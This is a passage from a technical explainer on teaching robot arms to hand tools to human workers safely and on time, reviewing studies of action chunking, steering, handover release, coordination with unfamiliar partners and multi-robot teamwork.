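Corrections take more runs to collect as the policy improves. Collecting 60 takeovers takes 300 runs if the policy fails in 20% of them, 400 if it fails in 15%, and 500 if it fails in 12%.

The totals are too close and the assumptions too rough to choose on cost alone. The totals also leave out engineering time for the reinforcement learning software, which could double the cost of practice for a team that has never used it. None of these studies tested handovers to a person, so it is unclear how much each option would reduce the failure rate.

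The choice of method should depend on the type of failure. If the arm misses bolts in unfamiliar tray layouts, generated variations are worth trying. If it finds the bolt but fumbles the grip, practice suits the problem because a camera can check the result. If it handles an unusual situation badly, such as a half-closed hand, the team needs corrections from someone who can show it what to do. New workers still call for new demonstrations, because practice with one dummy hand doesn't expose the robot to another person's habits.

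### Keeping the partner away from the mistakes

Corrections and practice both require a half-trained robot to make mistakes. A supervisor ready to take over doesn't make this safe for someone sitting at the bench. If the supervisor takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 25 cm a second travels 12.5 cm before it begins to brake, and a gripper about to deliver a screwdriver is closer to the fingers than that. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger, which is the case in the last few centimetres of a handover.

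Luo and colleagues found that policies improve faster when the person makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore, so a supervisor collecting data will also tend to wait a moment longer before interrupting a doubtful motion.

In their own road tests, Kelly and colleagues used a real car but simulated the parked cars. One person drove the corrections with a second steering wheel while a separate safety driver watched the vehicle. A team could do something similar at the bench:

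1. Replace the worker with a soft dummy hand on a force sensor, use blunt tools, and limit the arm's speed and force in its controller.
2. Have one person make the corrections and another hold the stop button, with no responsibility for the data.
3. Mount the dummy on a second small arm that replays recorded hand motions, including early reaches and sudden withdrawals. Better still, let a person out of reach steer it while watching the robot.
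4. Train in batches, and test each new version on the dummy before collecting more data. HIL-SERL updates the policy during practice, so nobody has tested the version that makes the next move.
5. Bring in a person only with a fixed, tested version and independent protection, such as a safety filter and a protective stop. At first, end the arm's path well short of the hand.

HIL-SERL and π∗0.6 both favour speed, and a reward for placing a bolt in the palm ignores force. Nobody reports hard contact when the robot practises on a dummy, so the policy may learn to press against the dummy for support. The team should penalise force on the dummy and fast motion near it, and count any dangerous contact as a failure even if the robot delivers the bolt.

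A dummy hand also doesn't reproduce most of the behavior that makes a human partner difficult to work with. A person may tighten their grip when the tool starts to slip, look away to talk to a colleague, or grow impatient with a slow robot. The second arm can replay a withdrawal, but only on a schedule, not in response to a gripper that approaches too fast. A person steering the arm remotely will react to the robot, but less cautiously than someone whose own fingers are at risk. The policy may also learn to rely on the appearance of the rubber.

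This undermines the reasoning behind DAgger, which works because the training data come from situations the policy itself reaches. Here the data come only from situations it reaches with a dummy, and a low error rate there doesn't establish a low error rate with a person. Step 5 recovers a little of the missing information, because a real worker still decides when to reach and whether to hesitate when the arm stops 20 cm short. The team can record those reactions and replay them on the dummy in the next round, but it still learns nothing about what the worker does once the worker and the arm are both holding the screwdriver.

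## Teaching a robot when to help a person

When a robot works with a person, an otherwise correct motion can still be an error if it comes at the wrong time. A robot working alone can usually take its time, because the bolt stays in the tray until the gripper arrives. But suppose a robot arm brings a screwdriver forward while a worker is holding a bracket in place with both hands. The worker has to let go of the bracket or carry on with the blade in front of them. If the arm comes too late, the worker has to wait for the screwdriver.

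The worker could ask aloud for each of the 400 handovers, but few people would put up with that for a whole shift. People who know a job tend to rely on implicit cues, such as an open hand or a bolt that has just been tightened. *GIVE* (2026), a method for fetching and handing over an object that a person points at, reports that ordinary VLAs mostly cannot read gestures. It therefore estimates the pose of the person's hand and draws rays from the fingertips on the camera image before the policy receives it.

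A policy can handle objects well and still time its actions badly. In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three policies on simulated tasks with an animated partner. In the tasks that needed close coordination, such as handovers, all three carried out the steps in the right order every time, but the best policy succeeded in only 50% of runs. The policy that responded fastest succeeded least often, in 37% of runs, so a quick response isn't necessarily well timed.

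### Separate modules or a single policy

Many collaborative robots run on separate modules that engineers design by hand, such as one that infers what the person wants and another that plans the motion. In *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction*, Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a robot that holds a metal frame steady while a person attaches a bracket. One program generates 100 possible grips, and other programs discard those that would cause a collision or that the arm can't reach, leaving about 15. When the worker says something like "hold it a little more to the left", a vision-language model picks a grip that fits. A second model checks the choice against the instruction, the robot moves, and another check compares pictures from before and after the movement.

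The real robot held the frame successfully in 66.7% of attempts. It chose the right tool every time on the first request and 75% of the time after a correction. With separate modules, engineers can often tell which one failed. Kato and colleagues found that the last check sometimes reported a failure when the robot had succeeded, which could lower the success rate. However, someone has to design every module, and this robot helps only when the worker speaks.

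The alternative is to train one policy *end to end*, from camera images to motion, on recordings of people working together. The policy learns the cue, the motion and the timing from the same data, so nobody has to define "ready for the next bolt". However, the team can't inspect the definition the policy has learned and has to infer it from the robot's behaviour.

In an early example, *Diffusion Co-Policy for Synergistic Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Ng, Liu and Kennedy (2023) taught a robot to carry a table with a person. They recorded pairs of people carrying a table and trained a diffusion model to predict both carriers' next actions. The robot then performed the actions predicted for it. This method did better than other learning methods in simulation and with a real partner, and the lead sometimes passed from one carrier to the other. But the carriers are always in contact through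 the table, so the robot has less need to judge from a picture when to start.

### Three assembly tasks

In *Learning to Assist*, Xu and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose VLA could learn shared assembly from recordings alone, with no module for intent. They used three tasks:

- *Blocks.* The person places four coloured blocks one at a time, and the robot answers each with a block of the matching colour. A purple block allows either red or blue, which shows whether the policy has kept both options.
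- *Chair.* The person bolts a seat and a back onto a small chair in either order. The robot has to see which part the person has started on, hand over the right screwdriver and bolts, and take the screwdrivers back at the end.
- *Radio.* This is the longest task, with demonstrations of 5.5 minutes on average. It has ten handovers of tools and parts, plus two steps in which the robot places something itself.

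For the blocks and the chair, the researchers compared a diffusion policy trained only on the task with a fine-tuned π0.5. Both learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, predicted motions in chunks of 16 and carried out eight from each chunk. They also ran each policy at 1.5 times the recorded speed. To avoid a jerk between chunks, the software could skip the first motion or two of a new chunk if a later one began closer to the arm's last commanded position. Each version did each task ten times with a partner who was not in the training data.

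| Policy | Blocks: progress | Blocks: time | Chair: progress | Chair: time | Chair: mistakes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 95% | 120 s | 50% | 318 s | 6.2 |
| Diffusion policy, sped up | 100% | 84 s | 50% | 275 s | 7.6 |
| π0.5 | 100% | 71 s | 100% | 121 s | 0.1 |
| π0.5, sped up | 100% | 63 s | 100% | 125 s | 0.1 |

On the chair task, almost all of the diffusion policy's mistakes were wrong choices, such as fetching the wrong screwdriver. To choose correctly, a model had to recognize which part the person had picked up, and π0.5 did this nearly every time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining. The gap between the two models is probably too large to be due to chance, but they also differ in design, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from pretraining.

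Running π0.5 faster saved eight seconds on the blocks task but no time on the chair task. In the blocks task, the person waits while the robot fetches and places a block. In the chair task, the robot often fetches the next bolt while the person is still working, so the person waits only for the last short movement to their hand. The bench job resembles the chair task. Speeding up the robot there would help only during the movement that ends at the worker's fingers, which is a good reason to keep the speed as it is.

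### How a handover leaks into the wait

When the researchers watched π0.5 closely, they found that it sometimes handed over an object before the person had put out a hand. The cause lies in the way training pairs each camera image with a chunk of future motions. An invented recording from the bench shows how it happens, at ten steps a second and with chunks of 16 motions:

1. The arm holds a screwdriver still for eight seconds while the worker tightens a bolt. This gives 80 frames of waiting.
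2. The worker opens a hand. The operator notices and starts to move the arm 0.4 seconds later.
3. Training pairs every frame with the 16 motions that followed it. For the last frame before the hand opens, these are five motions of keeping still and 11 of moving towards the worker.
4. That frame shows a busy worker, just like a frame from five seconds earlier, whose chunk consists entirely of keeping still.
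5. The policy learns that a busy worker usually means keeping still and occasionally means a handover. When the robot runs, the policy sometimes produces the handover.

Xu and colleagues call this *action leakage*. When a chunk extends past a change in what the partner wants, the policy learns to act before it could have observed the cue. In the example, the chunks for 11 of the 80 waiting frames include part of the handover. The execution horizon determines how much of that part the robot executes.

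| Execution horizon | Waiting frames where the robot would start too early |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 80 |
| 8 | 3 of 80 |
| 12 | 7 of 80 |
| 16 | 11 of 80 |

The horizon of 4 is safe here only because the operator took 0.4 seconds to react. An operator who correctly guesses the moment and moves the arm just as the hand opens creates three bad frames even at that horizon. Longer waits make the bad frames a smaller share of the recording but don't remove them. A 30-second wait still has 11 frames with a leaked handover, now out of 300. This fits the finding that extra recordings of waiting reduced early starts but didn't eliminate them.

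The operator could also deliberately wait at least 1.5 seconds after the hand opens before moving the arm. Every chunk that contains the movement would then begin with a frame that shows the open hand. However, the robot would learn to keep the worker waiting for 1.5 seconds each time, which adds up to ten minutes over a shift of 400 handovers. Xu and colleagues did not test this approach.

A robot that starts a handover too early can still stop before finishing it, because it looks again after each chunk of movements. But by then the arm has left its waiting position and may be in one that it passed through during the demonstrations only when reaching toward an open hand. The next chunk is then more likely to continue the handover than to move the arm back. Even small random movements during a long wait can carry the arm into such a position.

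Long action chunks keep a robot that works alone from getting stuck in a pause, but in a shared task they can make the robot stop waiting before its partner is ready.

### Holding the robot back

Xu and colleagues reduced early handovers without retraining the policy. Their method, *steering*, uses the positions where the arm waited in the demonstrations and draws a zone around each one. While the gripper is inside a zone, the software does the following:

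1. It draws 16 candidate chunks from the policy instead of one.
2. It scores each candidate. A chunk that ends near the waiting position scores high, and one that ends further away than the gripper is now loses points.
3. As the policy turns noise into motion, the software repeatedly copies the high-scoring candidates and drops the low-scoring ones. It then picks the best.
4. It shifts the chosen motions towards the waiting position, so that the arm doesn't creep out of the zone.

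When the worker opens a hand, all 16 candidates should head for it. If they all end outside the zone, the software stops pulling the arm back, and the handover goes ahead. The extra computation takes about 20 milliseconds.

To test steering, the researchers had a person sit still with their hands on the table for five minutes while the robot held an object ready. They repeated this eight times for each setting, with π0.5 at the higher speed, and counted complete handovers that nobody had asked for. They also measured *drift*, the total distance the gripper moved while it should have been waiting.

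| Execution horizon | Early handovers per trial, no steering | Early handovers per trial, steering | Drift, no steering | Drift, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.04 m | 0.49 m |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.29 m | 0.23 m |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.20 m | 0.24 m |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.06 m | 0.07 m |

At a horizon of 16, steering eliminated about 22 early handovers in 40 minutes of waiting. Both parts of the method were necessary. There were still 1.5 early handovers per trial with only the pull towards the waiting position, and 0.4 with only the selection of candidates. At a horizon of 12, which the researchers later used with the public, the comparison is about two early handovers against one, too few to show whether steering helped. The drop in drift is better evidence that it helped at that setting.

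A person sitting still is also easier for the robot to work with than a worker at a bench, who moves all the time. Xu and colleagues observed more false starts when the person moved. Steering has no effect once the gripper leaves the zone, so an arm that drifts out is as likely to hand over early as it would be without steering.

### How much data the handovers needed

Xu and colleagues used the Radio task to test how many demonstrations a collaborative task needs. They fine-tuned π0.5 separately on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 demonstrations, and ran each model five times with a partner it hadn't been trained on. With 20 demonstrations, the robot already handled the parts without errors. Most of the errors came from the handovers, which took up to 60 demonstrations to become reliable.

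Their explanation is that π0.5's pretraining included a lot of picking up and placing and probably no work with people. If so, recordings of other robots at work reduce the data needed for the tray side of the bench job much more than for the worker's side. Sixty Radio demonstrations total five and a half hours of recording and, at ten handovers each, contain about 600 handovers.

The researchers tested each model in only five runs. A model that got all 50 handovers right in those runs could still fail in up to about 6% of them, or 24 a shift at the bench. The researchers also trained only one model on each amount of data, so some of the differences between models may come from chance variation between training runs. In their later study with 16 people, the model trained on 100 demonstrations fumbled grips and failed about once per radio, so the clean handling at 20 demonstrations doesn't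 show that 20 is enough. The more believable result is that the models needed far fewer demonstrations to learn handling than to learn handovers.

### Sixteen people build a radio

For that study, Xu and colleagues recruited 16 people aged 19 to 55, nearly all with minimal experience of robots. Each person practised with a remotely controlled robot and then built the radio twice with π0.5. In one session the robot carried out four motions before looking again, without steering, and in the other it carried out 12, with steering. The study was partly meant to test whether carrying out more motions before looking again was worthwhile once steering had dealt with the early handovers. Neither setting produced a complete early handover.

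The longer horizon with steering was significantly faster, and fewer of its errors required someone to reset the arm. It made more small mistakes, such as missing a grip and trying again, but recovered from them quickly. Eleven of the 16 people preferred it and described it as smoother and faster. The other five thought the short horizon was more accurate.

The robot also bumped people's hands more often with the longer horizon, eight times in 16 sessions against once in 16 with the shorter one. With ten handovers per radio, that is about 5% of handovers against 0.6%. If the same rates held at the bench, there would be 20 bumps a shift against two or three. The difference is only just statistically significant and rests on nine bumps. Most were light touches, and nobody was hurt.

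The study tested only a long horizon with steering and a short horizon without it, because the researchers wanted to keep each visit under an hour. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of steering from that of the horizon.

### Why the faster robot bumps more hands

At the higher speed the robot carries out 15 motions a second, so a horizon of 12 lasts 0.8 seconds and a horizon of 4 lasts 0.27. If the worker's hand moves just after the robot records an observation, an arm travelling at 25 cm a second covers 20 cm with the long horizon, or 7 cm with the short one, before the policy can respond.

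At a long horizon, new camera images can't interrupt the robot's motions, which is also why it finishes sooner. Successive chunks may be inconsistent, so a robot that replans constantly hesitates and jerks. Xu and colleagues measured ten handovers at each setting and found smoother motion at longer horizons. They also saw the short-horizon robot take longer to commit to helping.

Steering does little about this, because it acts only near the waiting position and most of the danger is at the other end of the movement. An untested compromise for the bench is to use a long horizon between the tray and the waiting position and a short one from there to the hand. A policy with a longer memory might also hesitate less with a short horizon, as Zeng and colleagues found for robots working alone.

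The recorded demonstrations also contributed to the bumps. Most bumps happened when someone held a hand near the edge of the camera's view and higher than people had in the demonstrations. More varied hand positions in the training data might have prevented some bumps at either horizon.

The participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, the system's usability and how fluently they had worked with the robot, and no answer differed significantly between the two settings. Nobody mentioned the bumps as a source of discomfort in the interviews. This isn't very surprising, because at most eight of the 16 people felt any bump with the longer horizon, the bumps were usually light touches from a robot carrying a harmless part, and the questions were about the whole session. With 16 people, a questionnaire can also detect only large differences in opinion.

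A person's comfort also doesn't measure the hazard. A misplaced movement that feels minor with a plastic part would cut a finger with a blade, and someone who has just enjoyed working with a fast robot can't tell that its rate of contact is eight times higher. A team that had relied on the preferences would have chosen the longer horizon without learning about the increase in contact.

### When to let go

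The robot also has to decide when to open its gripper at the end of a handover. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) says the robot first has to establish that the person has touched the object, is pulling in the intended direction and is really taking it. The researchers fine-tuned a VLA on camera images, touch readings and the robot's joint positions, using demonstrations with eight people. They also added *compliance* at a level below the policy. It lets the arm give way when someone pulls on it, and it responds faster than the policy can.

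In the demonstrations, the compliant arm gives way when the partner pulls, and the gripper opens soon afterwards. The policy may therefore learn to open the gripper whenever something pushes the arm. If someone's elbow knocked the arm at the bench, the robot could then drop a screwdriver into their lap. The demonstrations should include some knocks and half-hearted tugs after which the gripper stays closed.

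A rule for letting go can also be explicit. In the simulation for *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), a partner passes a parcel to a robot and can release it only when the robot's hand is touching the parcel, the partner is carrying less than 80% of the parcel's weight and the partner's reach is at least 60% complete. For a robot that hands objects to a person, a bench team could set a similar condition on the force at the gripper and let the policy choose when to let go once that condition is met. These thresholds come from a simulated parcel, so the team would need to measure them again for a bolt.

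### What to record, test and count

Operators who know the order of a task tend to start the next step from memory, before their partner has given a cue. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote their recording rules to prevent this. Their dataset holds 164 hours of robots working in the presence of a person. Policies fine-tuned on about 200 of its recordings per task generally succeeded more often than policies trained on the same tasks without a person in the scene. The gain was largest when the person and the robot did separate jobs in a shared space and the robot had to give way. The same person was the partner in every test. Joint tasks such as handovers could not be compared in this way because they have no version without a person. In those tasks, the most common failure specific to working with a person was the robot starting a step before the partner had finished the previous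 one.

For the bench, several of these rules carry over to the recordings:

- The operator moves only after seeing the worker's cue, even when the next step is obvious.
- The worker draws a random waiting time before each cue, so the policy can't use the length of the wait as a substitute for the open hand.
- The worker moves quickly in some recordings and slowly in others.
- If the arm is about to touch the worker, the operator pulls it back at once, even if that spoils the handover.

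Xu and colleagues' results suggest adding examples of hands held high, low and at the edges of the camera's view. The team should also record the operator's reaction time to each cue and compare it with the length of the action chunks.

The tests can start with the dummy hand, then move to a person behind the protection described earlier:

- Leave the robot holding a tool for five minutes with no cue. Repeat this while the partner tightens bolts, stretches and reaches for a cup.
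- Give the cue at random moments, since the response takes longest when the hand opens just after the robot has looked.
- Run these tests and the earlier one, in which the worker pulls a hand away, both with and without steering at each execution horizon, so that the effects of the two don't get mixed up.

Song and colleagues score each of the robot's steps on whether it handled the object properly, followed the agreed order and cues, and avoided touching the person or anything the person was holding. A run succeeds only if every step passes on all three counts. A deliberate handover needs a different contact rule, because the worker is supposed to take hold of the tool, so the bench team should count unintended contact instead. It should keep separate totals for the following:

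- false starts and complete early handovers, per minute of waiting
- the delay between the cue and the first movement, including the longest one
- wrong tools, errors the robot recovered from and errors that needed a reset
- every unintended touch, with the hand's position, the tool and the execution horizon at the time
- tools released too early, and tools the worker had to pull free

Someone should count the touches from video, since the people who were touched may not report them.

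## Working with people the robot has not met

Workers go on holiday, swap shifts and leave, so a robot will eventually have to work with someone who was not in the recorded demonstrations. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA that coped with 16 new people, but An and colleagues' robot usually failed with one new person.

### Counting the kinds of partner

Suppose the workers at the invented bench differ in three habits:

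- *Order.* They want the bolts, the washers or the screwdriver first.
- *Timing.* They reach early, reach when ready, reach late, or open a hand and then withdraw it.
- *Handedness.* They take tools with the left hand or the right.

This gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 kinds of partner. If each kind needs 60 demonstrations, the team has to record 1,440, which takes 24 hours at one a minute.

The team can record far fewer if the policy can combine habits that it learned from different people.

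| What the recordings cover | Kinds of partner | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Every habit at least once | 4 | 240 |
| Every pair of habits | 12 | 720 |
| Every combination | 24 | 1,440 |

The plan that needs the fewest recordings works only if the habits don't affect each other. A left-handed worker who reaches early may put a forearm across the tray just as the gripper rises out of it. Recordings of right-handers who reach early and left-handers who reach late contain no example of this.

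Testing whether a policy works with new people requires keeping all of the test participants' recordings out of training. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated game in which two players move furniture-like objects through narrow gaps. The researchers collected more than 1,000 pairs of demonstrations from 36 people and divided them by participant, so a policy trained on one half had no data from the people in the other. A random split would have put the same person's habits in both halves and made the test too easy.

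They also created new training examples by swapping partners between recordings. The software swaps partners only where the player it is training starts and ends a stretch of motion in the same poses in both recordings. Without that check, a new example could pair a player who is pulling a sofa with a partner who has already let go.

### Conventions that strangers don't share

Two people who meet in a corridor can each step to their own left or right, and either works as long as both choose the same one. Many shared tasks contain choices like this, and partners who practise together settle them without noticing.

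In *self-play*, a policy learns by reinforcement learning with a copy of itself as the partner. Early in training, for example, the two copies might happen to pass each other on the left slightly more often, and earn more reward when they do. Training strengthens that choice until both always pass on the left. Neither copy then gains by trying the right, so the policy gets no practice with a partner who prefers it. If a task has three such choices, each with two equally good options, a stranger who chooses at random will match the policy on all three only one time in eight.

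A policy cloned from demonstrations with one worker can also depend on that worker's habits. If the worker always leaned forward before opening a hand, the robot may keep waiting when someone else opens a hand while sitting upright.

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success doesn't carry over to teamwork. In a two-player competitive game, a program can plan for the opponent's best move, and any mistake by the opponent only helps it. In the paper's example, the program expects 3 points but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the program relies on its partner to make the best move. In the example, it expects 8 points, but the partner makes a worse move and both get 1.

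### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for a shared reward. The study used five kitchens that called for different kinds of teamwork. One was so cramped that the cooks kept colliding, and another was divided so that neither cook could make a soup alone.

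The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used behaviour cloning on half the games to build a model of a human player, then trained a policy by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. They built a second model from the other half and used it in tests in place of a new person. For comparison, they also trained policies in self-play and in a population of programs that learned together.

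The self-play policies scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in. In one ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept bumping into a partner who came the other way until the partner gave up. The policy trained with the human model could either lead or follow its partner.

Sixty people then each played with one type of policy. The policy trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either alternative. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, where the human model was poor.

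Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results without recording anyone for training. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has three steps:

1. Train 32 self-play policies separately, each from a different random start, so that they arrive at different conventions.
2. Save each policy at the beginning of its training, halfway to its final score and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from helpless to expert.
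3. Freeze all 96 and train a new policy to work with any of them. Because the partners can't change, the new policy has to do the adapting.

Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games with a mix of policies. Teams with the new policy delivered the most soup, and people preferred that policy to every alternative, including one trained with a human model.

Including the unskilled partners in training made a large difference. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in simulated games after training with all three saved versions and after training with only the finished experts.

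| Test partner | All three versions | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play policies | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained policy | 8.6 | 1.0 |

People in the study stood still much more than a trained self-play policy did. A policy that has practised only with experts has never had to work around someone who stands in the way while thinking. The recordings at the bench should therefore include slow and confused partners as well as people who know the job.

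The comparison with the human model was a little unfair, because Strouse and colleagues built that model from half of a dataset with only five games per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many games. A single human model also represents a narrow sample of people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared models built from Carroll and colleagues' data with the people they were meant to imitate, and found that the models captured only some of the ways those people played.

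### What later work changed

Carroll and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that self-play might have to find the general habits people use if one policy had to cope with arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using software that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their policy practised only with itself, yet it scored higher with real people than a policy trained with a varied population in one kitchen. People also rated it a better partner than all the alternatives.

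This is probably because a convention such as "always use the top pot" is useless when the next kitchen has its pots somewhere else, while a habit such as moving out of a blocked path works in any kitchen. The result contradicts the view that self-play cannot produce a good partner for people, but it supports the earlier finding that self-play in a single kitchen does not.

The setting mattered in other studies too. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), a policy trained on a planned sequence of kitchens beat the alternatives with 20 human partners in all but the hardest of five new kitchens. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), who are not the *Moving Out* team, report in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that adding more varied partners often isn't enough to make a policy reliable with new ones. Zhang and Liang (2026) varied both partners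 and kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, and their method got the best results of those they compared.

None of these results comes from a robot. A cook in the game chooses among six actions and can walk into a partner without hurting anyone. The training also depends on a fast simulator. Jha and colleagues trained for 3 billion steps in about five hours, at up to 10 million steps a minute. A real robot acting ten times a second would need nine and a half years. To use the method at the bench, a team would need a simulated worker who reaches, hesitates and pulls on a screwdriver realistically. An easier way to apply the results is to change the tray and the seating between workers while recording, so that the policy can't associate one person's habits with one layout.

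### Learning one person's habits

A robot that works with the same person all week can learn that person's habits during the job. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) describes a system that does this on a real robot arm. The arm mixes paint from a left tray and a right tray while a person prepares a vice and clamps a workpiece into it. Either the arm or the person can then brush on the paint.

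The robot has to choose which tray to visit first before it can see which hand the person will use for clamping. If it chooses wrongly, the arm and the hand end up in the same place. After each round, the system updates an estimate of how long the person takes over each step and another of where the person's hand goes. It then picks the plan with the lowest

total time + γ × closeness to the person

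where γ is the weight on keeping clear. Early rounds also reward trying different divisions of the work, so that the system sees the person do more of the steps.

The weight γ determines what the robot does with someone new. At γ = 12, it picks an order at random and may get in the person's way. At γ = 25, it takes a slower path around the area where the person's hand might be, and at γ = 85, it waits until the person has finished clamping. Once it has learned which hand the person uses, it chooses the right order at all three settings and no longer needs to wait or detour.

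Thirty-two people did seven rounds with each of four versions of the system. Learning where people moved kept the robot significantly farther from them, and learning how long they took significantly reduced the time spent. People ranked the versions that learned their movements higher and reported that the robot got in their way less.

The researchers told half of the participants to clamp with the left hand and half with the right, and trained half to brush quickly and half slowly. This made people's behaviour consistent, as the system assumes it is. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or a reaction to the robot could change someone's behaviour.

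A simplified calculation shows what happens then. Suppose the system rates how likely a worker's hand is to be on the left side of the bench, from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.5, scores a left-handed reach as 0.9 and a right-handed one as 0.1, and gives the starting value the same weight as one reach. After seven left-handed reaches the estimate is

(0.5 + 7 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.85

If the worker then hurts a finger and changes hands, it takes seven right-handed reaches to bring the estimate back to 0.5. After a full shift of 400 left-handed reaches, it takes 400 right-handed reaches. The team should have the system gradually give old reaches less weight, and reset it whenever a different worker sits down.

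In *cross-training*, partners swap roles during practice, which helps both learn faster. Nikolaidis and Shah developed a version for human-robot teams in 2013. A robot arm at the bench can't tighten bolts, so it can't fully swap roles with the worker, but the worker and the teleoperator can trade places while recording demonstrations. The worker would show when a tool should arrive, and the operator would experience waiting for one.

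A robot could also estimate what its partner physically cannot do. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies this with pairs of robots. One robot estimates the other's physical limits from one to eight demonstrations before the two attempt a new task. Similarly, a robot at the bench could notice that a worker with a stiff shoulder never reaches above a certain height, and deliver items below that height.

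### When both partners adapt

People also adjust to robots. Carroll and colleagues noticed that players learned the route a self-play policy stuck to and stayed out of its way. They suspect this is why the policy trained with a human model had a smaller advantage with real people than with simulated players, which couldn't adapt.

A rising team score can therefore mean that the robot has improved or that the worker has learned to compensate for it. Operators can test this by pairing the robot with a new worker after a month. If performance drops back to where it started, most of the improvement came from the first worker learning to compensate.

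Problems can also arise when both sides adjust at once. In the corridor, two people who both switch sides after each near-collision never get past each other. If each switches at random half the time, they have a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, and if only one switches, they pass immediately. This suggests keeping the robot's habits fixed during a shift at the bench, changing them only between shifts, and telling the worker about any changes. No study here tested that rule, and participants in Cuellar and colleagues' study coped well with a plan that could change every round.

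### Teams of robots

Robots that work together without exchanging messages face the same problem, because each must use its own sensors to predict what its partner will do. *Robots that Collaborate* trains two mobile robots to spread cloths, collect laundry and carry a painting. Robot A first learns with a person holding the other end of the object. An operator then steers robot B while A runs its learned policy at varying speeds and with small delays, so B's training includes the mistakes A actually makes. Finally, both robots run together, and a person corrects A when the teamwork starts to fail.

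The researchers compared this with training each robot separately and with leaving out the final corrections. Every method used 80 recordings per robot. "Waiting" is the share of times a robot properly slowed, paused or resumed when its partner was late.

| Task | Success: separate | No corrections | Full method | Waiting: separate | No corrections | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed throw | 23% | 37% | 53% | 27% | 35% | 68% |
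| Tablecloth | 43% | 60% | 67% | 47% | 62% | 70% |
| Laundry | 50% | 63% | 70% | 32% | 48% | 72% |
| Painting | 33% | 47% | 57% | 34% | 49% | 69% |

Judging by the exact percentages, each task probably had 30 trials. If so, the full method succeeded in 74 of 120 trials and separate training in 45, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The corrections alone raised successes from 62 to 74, which could be due to chance. The corrections had a clearer effect on waiting. When someone paused robot B during the tablecloth task, a separately trained robot A kept pulling until B lost its grip, while a robot A trained with the full method slowed down and waited. The researchers warn that too many corrections could make a robot wait when it doesn't need to.

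*CoRE* (Zhou, Qian and colleagues, 2026) runs a copy of the same policy on every robot in the team. The copies get no label identifying their robot or its job. During a handover, the same robot has to hold an object, offer it and then let go, so its network has four branches that can specialise in different behaviours. A small selector combines two of them for each planned motion. In training, the selector learns to favour the branches whose predictions come closest to the demonstrated action.

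On RoboFactory, a set of five simulated tasks for two to four robots, the shared policy succeeded in 84.2% of runs. A central controller that saw everything reached 90.4%, and separately trained policies reached 14.0%. The shared policy did much worse on one task, in which four robots take a photograph, succeeding in 29 of 100 runs compared with 96 for the central controller. On two real arms, it succeeded in 91.3% of trials across five tasks, with 30 demonstrations of each.

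These robots always worked with a partner they had trained for. Copies of the same policy share every convention in the demonstrations, and the developers can update all the copies at once. A worker who joins the team knows none of those conventions, so a high score between robots is weak evidence of how well either robot would work with a person.

### Trust, surprise and people missing from the data

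Trust is useful when it matches what the robot can do. A worker who trusts a robot arm keeps a hand closer to it. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 participants played a cooperative game. They scored higher with a policy that adapted to their strategy, and trusted it more than they trusted one of the two alternatives. The questionnaire measured only how much people trusted their partner, so a high rating doesn't establish that the partner deserved it.

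Suppose the arm makes a sudden wrong movement in one of every 1,000 handovers. A cautious new worker has a hand in its path 10% of the time, so at 400 handovers a shift the arm hits the hand about once in 25 shifts. After a month of smooth work, the hand is in the path 60% of the time, and the arm hits it about once in four shifts. The robot hasn't changed, but it hits the worker six times as often. A team that measures contact only during a worker's first week will underestimate the later rate.

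A robot arm that has adapted to one worker can surprise another. If it has learned to pass tools on the left, someone who fills in for ten minutes won't have been warned to expect that. For a person the system doesn't recognise, a safer default is Cuellar and colleagues' most cautious setting, in which the arm waits while it is uncertain where the person's hand will go.

Some kinds of people are missing from the data. Xu and colleagues' participants were 19 to 55 years old, and Cuellar and colleagues' were 18 to 35. A child at a factory open day may grab the gripper from below, and a visitor may lean in from the side to point at something. The policy will still produce a motion, because nothing in behaviour cloning makes it stop when a person is unlike those in the data.

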